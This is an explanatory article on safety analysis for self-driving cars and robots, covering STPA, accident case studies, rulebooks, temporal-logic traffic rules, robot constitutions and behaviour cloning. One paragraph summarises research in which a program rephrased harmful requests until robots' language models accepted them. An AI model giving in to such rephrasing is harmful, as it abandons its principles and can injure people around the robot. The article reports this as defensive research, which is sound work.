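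Analysts can extend the method by counting more kinds of problems as failures. Larwood and colleagues apply it to the exchanges between a person and a machine, using an invented program that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. One of their failure modes is advice that the controller can't understand in time, and they trace both its effects and its causes. A controller who repeatedly gets such advice may start to ignore the program or accept its advice without understanding it. Possible causes include data from the edge of the operating domain and a recommended order that keeps changing in response to tiny changes in the input. All of this can happen without any part of the program breaking. They have worked through only this example, so it is unclear how much analysts would find by using the extended method in a real control tower.

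### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from the machine's actions. In the *STPA Handbook*, she explains that the method covers both component failures and accidents in which components interact unsafely although none has failed.

Slides from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, use the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as an example. The lander's software was supposed to cut the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors could also produce a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. Although investigators had no data from the descent, their most probable explanation is that the software treated this false signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.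 If so, the sensors behaved normally for their type and the software followed its requirements.

Thomas (2020), an introduction to STPA by Leveson's MIT colleague John Thomas, divides the method into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. For a driverless taxi it would include the company's managers, its remote staff, the driving software and the vehicle.
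3. Take each command, or control action, and find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

In the third step, the analyst asks four questions about every control action. Thomas (2013) sets these questions out as the columns of a table. The answers below are invented for the control action of pulling away, in a driverless taxi that has stopped at the kerb.

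| Question about pulling away | Example of an unsafe case |
|---|---|
| Could it be unsafe if the taxi doesn't do it? | The taxi has stopped across the exit of a fire station and stays there when an engine has to leave. |
| Could it be unsafe if the taxi does it? | The taxi pulls away while the passenger's coat is caught in the door. |
| Could the taxi do it too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The taxi pulls out before it has signalled, or after the gap in the traffic has closed. |
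| Could the taxi stop doing it too soon or continue too long? | The taxi halts halfway out, with its rear end across the cycle lane. |

The analyst turns each answer into a safety requirement by negating it. The coat case gives the requirement that the taxi must not pull away while anyone is attached to it.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for ways the taxi could break this requirement. The door sensor may have failed, which failure mode analysis would also have found. But the sensor may be working while the software treats a closed door as proof that the passenger is clear. Or a member of the remote staff, who can see the queue behind the taxi but not the side of the car, may tell it to move on. STPA leads the analyst to these explanations because it examines the controller's assumptions as well as its components. The software's assumption that a closed door means the passenger is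 clear is false built-in knowledge and needs to be corrected.

Analysts must still think of the circumstances themselves when they answer the four questions. One who has never thought about coats will write that the taxi might pull away when a passenger is in the doorway, and move on. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to do the last step, partly so that reviewers can check a set of scenarios for gaps. Reviewers can then confirm that the team has considered every command and piece of feedback in its diagram, but it is harder to see how any formal method could reveal something the team left out of the diagram.

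### Which method finds more

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, failure mode analysis and fault tree analysis in a controlled experiment in 2015. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In the experiment, 21 students used the methods to analyse a train-door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They found more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with the older methods, but took longer. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand and use.

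This only modestly supports Leveson's claim that her method suits software. The analysts were 21 beginners, and the number of requirements on a list is only a rough guide to how many accidents it would prevent. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also develop software tools for STPA, so they were not neutral.

In a 2019 case study, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure mode analysis to a collision-avoidance system for cars, and both methods found hazards of nearly every type. Failure mode analysis found more hazards from component failures, while STPA found more from software errors. A team with enough time would therefore do well to use both. If a machine's main risk is a wrong tactical decision, its designers have more reason to begin with STPA.

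STPA produces many combinations of action and circumstance, and a language model can suggest more of them much faster than a team can. In their 2025 journal article *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable on its own, but the results could be better than those of human experts when the work was carefully divided between the model and people. Prompts written specifically for STPA improved the output, while general prompt-writing advice made no significant difference.

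Qi and colleagues first circulated their work in 2023, and language models have improved enormously since, so their finding that the models were unreliable is probably out of date. Their experiment also leaves open whether a model can find hazards that nobody has described before. Accident reports are likely to be in the training data, so a model that lists a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk as a hazard for a driverless car may be repeating reports of a famous crash. A fairer test would be to have a model list hazards for a new machine and then see which of them occurred. Someone also has to check the suggestions, and they could miss the few hazards that matter in a list of five thousand, most of them trivial.

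### Known and unknown hazards

ISO published a standard in 2022 for hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. It is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", and it complements the functional-safety standard ISO 26262. It divides the situations a vehicle may meet by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous, which gives four areas:

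| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car brakes correctly on a wet road, and the team has tested this. | The team knows that low sun can blind the camera. |
| **Unknown** | The car would pass a parade float safely, but nobody has thought about it. | The car would drive into a flooded underpass, and nobody has thought about it. |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas until they can accept the remaining risk. They can reduce a known hazard by improving the design or restricting the operating domain, for instance by keeping the car off the road when the sun is low. They search for unknown hazards through hazard analysis, simulation or test driving, and each one they find moves into the known area, where they can work on it. They can only estimate how many unknown hazards are left.

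The floods show that a known hazard can remain a hazard for months. Waymo knew after 20 April that its cars might drive into deep water. Its restrictions reduced how often the cars would encounter deep water, but they still encountered some in Atlanta. A change in the world or the machine can also make a tested situation hazardous without anybody noticing.

Three accidents show how an analysis can miss a hazard. A useful question about each is whether the analysts could have obtained the missing information beforehand. After a crash, anyone can name the question they should have asked, which makes it too easy to conclude that a better method would have prevented the accident.

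### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused the inertial reference system from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well. This system measures the rocket's position and motion, and its software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded the limit.

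The programmers had designed the system to treat such an error as a hardware fault and shut down. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it was running the same software. The main computer then misread a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, which tore the rocket apart.

An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that the engineers had considered the risk of overflow. They identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left three unprotected because they judged that these could not get too large or had a wide safety margin, which was correct for Ariane 4. The calculation that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it continued to run because Ariane 4 had needed it.

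The code was sound in its old operating domain, but nobody had stated that domain in a form that would have raised an alarm when the rocket changed. Ariane 5's planned trajectory was available, but the engineers had not put it in the requirements for the reused system. According to the board, a ground test that fed the system simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. A failure mode analysis that assumed random hardware faults would have been falsely reassuring, because a backup protects against a random fault but not against an error that both units share. Engineers who reuse a component should therefore list what it assumes about its surroundings and check each assumption against the new machine or setting, such as when a driverless taxi moves from a dry city to a rainy one.

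### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

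| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as "other", an unknown object, and predicted that she would stay still. |
| 4.2 | The software classified her as a vehicle again, still with no movement. |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
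| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle that was not moving. |
| 2.5 | It predicted that the bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane. |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her. |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no time left to steer round her, and began a one-second delay. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended. The car began to slow gently and sounded an alert. |
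| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel. |

Uber's car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, which was enough time to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

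Uber's engineers had made the software wait for a second to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms, and they relied on the operator to handle emergencies. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with their own system. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB judged that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed.

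Better analysis would almost certainly have found the faults in this case. Every driver knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Applying STPA's questions to braking leads an analyst to both faults, since the car might fail to brake for someone outside a crosswalk or might brake too late because of the delay. But a company has to carry out the analysis, and the NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had neither a formal safety plan nor a dedicated safety manager. When Uber later ran its revised software on the sensor data from the crash, the simulated car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before impact.

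### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control.

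Here a component did fail, and Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. They rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. A higher rating would have required stronger protection, such as comparing the readings of two sensors.

The NTSB examined this assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that caused the movement. In the accidents, that reading also made the control column shake and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to find one fault among several alarms, some of them misleading. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and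 that the company had recognised the result as catastrophic.

So Boeing already had evidence against its assumption. Using STPA instead might have helped a little, since it includes pilots in the control structure and makes the analyst ask what information reaches them. But an analyst using STPA can still assume that the crew will respond within four seconds. Boeing needed to test that assumption with ordinary airline crews and every alarm sounding, and to require the team to revise the hazard rating if those crews took longer than assumed. Companies that rely on a remote operator or a safety driver to rescue a driverless car make the same kind of assumption about human response, and can test it in the same way.

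## Writing tactical rules and deciding which one wins

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them too soon. When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers generally have to wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. On 10 December Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems because of this behaviour, and it explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

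Waymo had designed its cars to wait for school buses and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. The two rules rarely conflict, because a car that waits at a distance from a parked bus isn't in its way. But on 20 August Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

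Earlier releases also contained the features for keeping clear of priority vehicles, but Waymo found the behaviour only in the August release and later ones. By this account, the engineers had changed the component that supplied the two rules with facts, but not the rules themselves, and the new facts brought the rules into conflict.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software. It reaches most of the fleet in mid-September. |
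| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the arm retracts. |
| 25 September | A Waymo car receives the first of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour. |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause. |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates every affected car. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November. |
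| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to issue a recall. |

The fix changed the rules' priority so that a car no longer puts clearing the way above staying still for a school bus. It also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways. Waymo knew of no collisions and pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

That is only partly reassuring, given how close some of the cars came to children. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report of this case. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so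 the agency thought there had very likely been others.

### After the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports.

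The fix may have reduced incidents despite the agency's finding, because Waymo's cars ran the faulty software widely for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the fifty weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.6. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA treats the totals as confidential. Waymo's reply is weak evidence too, because a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

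Still, the fix did not end the problem. By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 cases, including some after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons, which would have restricted their operating domain. NHTSA has not yet established why the later cases happened. They may not have the same cause as the earlier ones, since in one January case the car drove on after receiving advice from a person in Michigan (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026).

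### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

The fault in Waymo's software combined a false fact with a wrong priority, but a false fact alone can cause a failure. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

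Patriot's computer classifies objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answer an electronic identification signal. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began descending towards its airfield from about 18,000 feet. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

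The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched in accordance with their rules for self-defence. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board listed the classification criteria as one of eight contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that produced no warning in the cockpit. A working reply to the battery's encrypted signal would have prevented the attack. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little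 information about other aircraft in the area. The planners of the return routes had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The software alone was therefore not to blame, although tighter criteria might well have prevented the shooting.

The criteria were particularly unsuitable for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the main campaign, and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the computer had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong more than half the time. The board judged that largely automatic operation and trust in the software would be needed against heavy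 missile attacks, but were poorly suited to this war.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army since the late 1970s, had seen this danger long before. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. An engineer at the main contractor had told him that the rules for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another.

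After the Tornado, commanders added a precaution. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched. This worked only if officers remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. A missile fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

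Broad criteria help protect the battery's own crew. If engineers tighten them, the battery is more likely to miss a missile of an unexpected type, which could kill the crew. The right balance depends on the enemy's weapons and the number of friendly aircraft nearby, and both vary from one war to the next. Engineers who supply such a system worldwide can't fix the balance in advance, so they need to give local commanders a tested way to adjust it.

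### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, proposed a method for ranking rules. Each rule is a formula that scores a possible course of events by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with a ranking that can be partial, so designers may leave two rules unranked if they have no view about which matters more.

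Under this method, manoeuvre A is at least as good as manoeuvre B if, for every rule on which A scores worse, A scores better on some higher-ranked rule. A better score on a lower-ranked rule therefore never makes up for a worse score on a higher-ranked one.

The school-bus case makes a convenient example, although the scores here are invented and Waymo's software may work quite differently. A car has stopped for a school bus and can either wait or drive on. There are three rules:

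- **Safety:** do not hit anyone. The score is the predicted severity of any collision.
- **Stop arm:** do not pass a school bus while its arm is out. The score is the number of metres driven past the arm.
- **Priority vehicles:** do not block them. The score is the number of seconds of delay that the car causes.

Suppose the software wrongly predicts that the car is blocking the bus.

| Rule | Wait | Drive on |
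|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 | 0 |
| Stop arm | 0 | 8 |
| Priority vehicles | 12 | 0 |

The designers have ranked safety highest, but the two manoeuvres tie on it. Waiting does worse on the priority-vehicle rule, and driving on does worse on the stop-arm rule. If the designers haven't ranked those two rules, neither manoeuvre is better, and the car's planner has to choose in some other way, perhaps at random. If they rank the stop arm above priority vehicles, the car waits, and if they rank them the other way round, it drives on past the children.

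Many planners instead multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. With a weight of 10 for the stop arm and 1 for priority vehicles, driving on gets a penalty of 80 and waiting gets 12, so the car waits. But if the software predicts a delay of more than 80 seconds, which a bus lowering a wheelchair lift could easily cause, the car drives on. One of the January incidents that the NTSB is investigating involved a bus on a special-needs route, though nobody has said that such weights played a part. With a strict ranking, no delay would justify passing the arm.

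Strictness also has a drawback. If safety always comes first, a car should block an ambulance for ten minutes to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of scratching someone. Designers can prevent this by counting any risk below some threshold as zero, but the threshold they choose is another piece of built-in knowledge that can be wrong.

Designers may also want to change a rulebook without losing what they have already checked. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes preserve earlier decisions. If designers rank two previously unranked rules or add a new rule at the bottom, any manoeuvre that was strictly better than another stays better. A company could therefore start from a general rulebook and add the priorities of a particular country. Reversing a ranking, however, can overturn decisions that engineers have already tested and approved.

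Ranking the rules takes a lot of work. Twenty rules make 190 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, although designers can cover many pairs at once by sorting the rules into groups. They also have to think of the rules in the first place, such as the rule that a police officer's hand signal outranks a green light. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two November recalls, one of which happened because Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped for such signals.

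Helou, Dusi and colleagues tested how well a rulebook matches what people want from a car in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They prepared several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios and asked people which of two ways they preferred. They then compared a rulebook, written by experts who had no access to these answers, with statistical models trained on the answers, using the same 14 driving rules for all of them. Those rules were enough to predict the preferences with high accuracy, and the rulebook was somewhat less accurate than the trained models but easier to interpret. The answers also pointed to rules that the experts had left out. The team included researchers at Motional, the successor to nuTonomy, so they had an interest in the method. Because the study covered only 92 scenarios from a limited operating domain, it included few of the rare conflicts that cause recalls.

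### Traffic rules in temporal logic

The rules in a rulebook must be precise enough for a computer to score. Most traffic law isn't that precise, and much of it concerns the order in which things happen. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and timing. It adds operators like "always", "until" and "within three seconds" to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic.

Texas law on school buses is fairly easy to translate. A driver who has stopped for one may proceed when the bus moves off, when its driver signals to go ahead, or when the bus turns off its visual signals. In temporal logic, the rule for staying put could read:

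always ((stopped for bus and signals on) → (stay still until (bus moves or driver signals or signals off)))

A program can check this statement against a recorded drive or a manoeuvre the car might make. Some versions of the logic also calculate the margin by which the drive or manoeuvre satisfies or violates the statement, and designers can use that margin as the score in a rulebook.

An engineer who writes the rule formally has to settle questions that the law leaves open. For example, "until" has two meanings in temporal logic. The strong version requires that one of the three events eventually happen, which a car can't guarantee. The weak version lets the car wait forever if none of them happens. The weak version is the sensible choice, but a car that follows it will never get past a bus that has broken down with its lights flashing, unless somebody signals. An engineer who notices this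 can add a case, such as asking a person for help after five minutes.

Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich translated a set of German motorway rules into formal logic in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). One of these requires a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A car could break this rule just because another driver cut in, so the formal version allows it a set time to restore the distance. The legal text doesn't specify how long, so whoever formalizes the rule has to decide.

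Formal rules are also easier to check against each other. A program can search for situations in which no manoeuvre satisfies two rules, such as the head-on meeting near an aerodrome in the Rules of the Air, but it will find conflicts only in situations its model can represent. In Waymo's case, the program would have found no conflict if a waiting car never blocked the bus in its model.

### Correct rules and false facts

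A good ranking of the rules protects a car from some false facts. In the invented example, the software is wrong about blocking the bus, but that error affects only the rule about priority vehicles. If the stop-arm rule ranks higher, the car waits anyway. This is presumably why Waymo changed the priority.

The protection disappears when the error concerns the higher rule. If the camera misses the stop arm because of low sun, driving on scores zero on all three rules. It is then at least as good as waiting under any ranking, and better if the software predicts that waiting would cause any delay. The Tornado case involved the same kind of error. The crew followed a reasonable rule that lets a battery defend itself against an incoming missile, but the object was not a missile.

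False facts also get into formal rules through the quantities they refer to. A common formula for the safe distance adds the distance the car travels before it starts to brake to the difference between the two vehicles' braking distances. Suppose both vehicles are doing 30 metres a second, the car takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the stored braking strengths are 8 m/s² for the car and 10 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. The car needs

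30 × 0.3 + 30²/(2 × 8) − 30²/(2 × 10) = 9 + 56.25 − 45 = 20.25 metres.

If worn tyres have reduced the car's real braking strength to 6 m/s², the second term rises to 75 and the car needs a distance of 39 metres. At 25 metres it would satisfy the formal rule but still hit the vehicle ahead in an emergency stop. A program that checks compliance with the rule would report no violation.

Designers can reduce the damage by making the rules account for uncertainty. Suppose the software estimates a 5 per cent chance that the arm is out. If it acts on its best guess, it treats the arm as retracted and drives on. If it scores the average violation instead, driving eight metres past the arm scores 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which is worse than zero, so the car waits. But the estimate is almost never exactly zero for a parked school bus, so a strictly ranked rule would stop the car at almost every one. Designers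 again need a threshold, and they also need reliable estimates, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

For Patriot, caution is harder to define because wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire can both kill people. If the battery holds fire whenever a target's identity is uncertain, a real missile may destroy it. Better information helps more than a better rule here. The Defense Science Board wanted improved identification equipment and data links between air-defence systems, and more control for the operators.

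Engineers can also look for false facts whenever they change a component that feeds the rules. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and must have met many school buses. Engineers might have exposed the conflict before release by running the new prediction method on recordings of those encounters and counting how often the car would have moved off early. Waymo has not said in its filing whether it ran such a test. But an engineer in August 2025 had no particular reason to single out school buses from everything else a change in prediction could affect.

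### Written principles and language models

With all these methods, someone has to write a rule for each kind of situation. Designers can instead write broad principles in ordinary language and have a language model apply them to whatever situation arises. Google DeepMind calls such a set of principles a robot constitution.

Its first version was part of AutoRT, a system for collecting training data with many robots at once, which Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues describe in *AutoRT* (2024). A robot drives around an office building, and a vision model describes what is in front of the camera. A language model suggests tasks, such as wiping a table, and then checks each one against the constitution. The most general principles follow the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, beginning with the law against injuring people. More specific ones forbid tasks that involve people, animals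 or sharp objects, and others reflect the robot's build, such as its having only one arm. Over seven months the system collected about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,000 different tasks. In addition to the constitution, DeepMind made the robots stop automatically if the force on their joints got too high, and had a person with an off switch keep them in view.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at DeepMind then built a test for such principles, the ASIMOV benchmark, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used generative models to turn real images and hospital reports of injuries into undesirable situations for a robot. A model is asked what would be acceptable in each situation, and its score is the share of its answers that agree with people's.

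They also used the models to write constitutions. One process drafts rules from the data, and another adds exceptions and other nuances. For instance, an amended rule against handling knives might let a robot put a clean knife in a drawer when no one is near. In March 2025, the best of these constitutions reached 84.3 per cent agreement, higher than models reached with constitutions written by people or with none. Language models have improved greatly since, so current ones would probably do better. In a second version of the benchmark later that year, DeepMind researchers added videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous, and tested whether models recognise when to intervene.

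An agreement rate of 84.3 per cent means that the model disagreed with people about one time in six. That would be far too often for a machine in constant contact with the public if every decision were as hard as the test questions. Most are easier, and some disagreements are harmless, such as refusing to carry a safe cup, so the score doesn't translate into an accident rate. The model also only had to answer questions, whereas a robot has to find the knife with its own camera and then carry out its decision without dropping the knife.

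A constitution is attractive mainly because it can cover cases its writers never considered. A principle about not distressing people might lead a delivery robot to wait for a funeral procession, although nobody wrote a rule about funerals. This is the kind of implied term that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to infer. But a reviewer who approves the principle still can't tell from its wording what the robot will do. Hart's problem with interpreting a ban on vehicles in the park applies here too, except that a language model does the interpreting instead of a judge, and it may interpret the same principle differently after an update. Adding detail makes the interpretation more predictable, but the principle then misses cases its writers didn't foresee.

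A model that takes instructions in ordinary language can also follow harmful ones. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) describes a program that rephrases a harmful request until a robot's language model accepts it. The researchers tested it on a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a language model for driving. In many of their tests, every attempt succeeded. Those models are now old, and developers have since strengthened their defences. Anyone who approves such a robot should still assume that some users will try to persuade it to abandon its principles, which they could not do with a rule written as a formula, such as one about stop arms.

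A constitution also doesn't help when the system has its facts wrong. Even with a good principle such as "Never pass a school bus while children are getting off," a car will drive past the bus if it hasn't detected the stop arm. A language model might infer from the whole scene that a yellow bus with children beside it has probably stopped to let them off, but it would have little time to do so in a moving car.

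Designers can benefit from the model without putting it in the car. They could give it a draft rulebook and ask for situations in which two rules conflict, then decide the ranking themselves and write it formally. The car would then apply a fixed rule at full speed, and a reviewer could read that rule.

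## Learning tactics from human demonstrations

Some tactics are easier to demonstrate than to write down. An experienced driver can merge into slow traffic every day without being able to state the smallest acceptable gap. Engineers can have a machine copy such drivers, and the simplest way to do this is behaviour cloning:

1. People do the task while sensors record the situation and the person's action many times a second. One record might pair a camera image with a steering angle and a pedal position.
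2. Engineers set some of the recordings aside for testing.
3. A training program feeds the other situations to a neural network, compares each output with what the person did, and adjusts the network's settings to reduce the difference.
4. Engineers check how well the network predicts the actions in the recordings they set aside.
5. On the road, the network receives live sensor data, and its output controls the car.

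Engineers call the finished network a policy, a procedure that assigns an action to each situation. None of these steps involves a traffic rule or a collision, and an action counts as correct if a person took it. Cloning can produce bad tactics from recordings of flawless driving as well as from recordings of bad driving.

### Copying bad demonstrators

If most of the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a car trained to copy them will too, and more recordings of the same drivers will only make the copy more accurate. This effect is hard to measure on roads, where nobody can sort thousands of drivers by skill, but easier to study with robot arms, because experimenters choose who demonstrates.

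Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people steer a simulated robot arm remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of each task. In the "can" task the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another, and in the harder "square" task it fits a square nut over a rod. The researchers trained one network that uses only the current observation and another that also uses recent ones. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

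| Training demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the inexperienced pair | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 from the adequate pair | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 from the experienced pair | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 experienced and 100 inexperienced | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Robots trained by worse demonstrators clearly performed worse. But adding the inexperienced pair's recordings to the experienced pair's made the network without memory worse and the one with memory slightly better. The second network's gain on the square task, from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent, is uncertain because it rests on three training runs that varied by several points. However, adding the same recordings to the adequate pair's also improved the network with memory on both tasks. Good demonstrations were still more valuable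 than mixed ones, since 200 from a single experienced operator gave 84.0 per cent on the square task.

The inexperienced operators were mostly slow and clumsy, but they were trying to do the task correctly. In a separate test, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one in which the arm tossed the can outside the bin. The network with memory succeeded 70 per cent of the time when trained on these demonstrations, compared with at least 98.7 per cent on every mixture of clumsy and competent ones. A driver who rolls through stop signs is more like the operator tossing the can outside the bin than the clumsy operators, so the result about mixed data may not carry over to rule-breaking.

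Engineers can filter out bad demonstrations, but identifying them is hard. *CUPID* (2025) reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing demonstrations at random. Its method trains a policy, lets the robot try the task, and estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered the robot's success. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) instead ranks demonstrations by a statistical measure of how closely actions depend on situations. On the can task, filtering this way beat training on all the data by over 10 per cent. On a harder task, in which a real robot put a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better, probably because the robot needed the extra demonstrations.

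Correcting a bad demonstration can be better than deleting it. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) examines robots that learn to follow written instructions from recordings, some of which are labelled with the wrong instruction. Training on all the recordings gave 73.8 per cent success. Removing those that a program flagged as mislabelled gave 78.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance, and correcting their labels gave 90.0 per cent. When a different program flagged the errors, removal gave 67.5 per cent, which is worse than leaving the errors in.

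These filters might not catch the rolling stops. A driver who rolls through a stop sign usually arrives safely and a little sooner, so a filter that keeps recordings of successful drives will keep that one unless someone has defined success to include obeying the sign. Engineers who chose cloning to avoid writing traffic rules may have to write some anyway to check the recordings.

### Cases missing from the recordings

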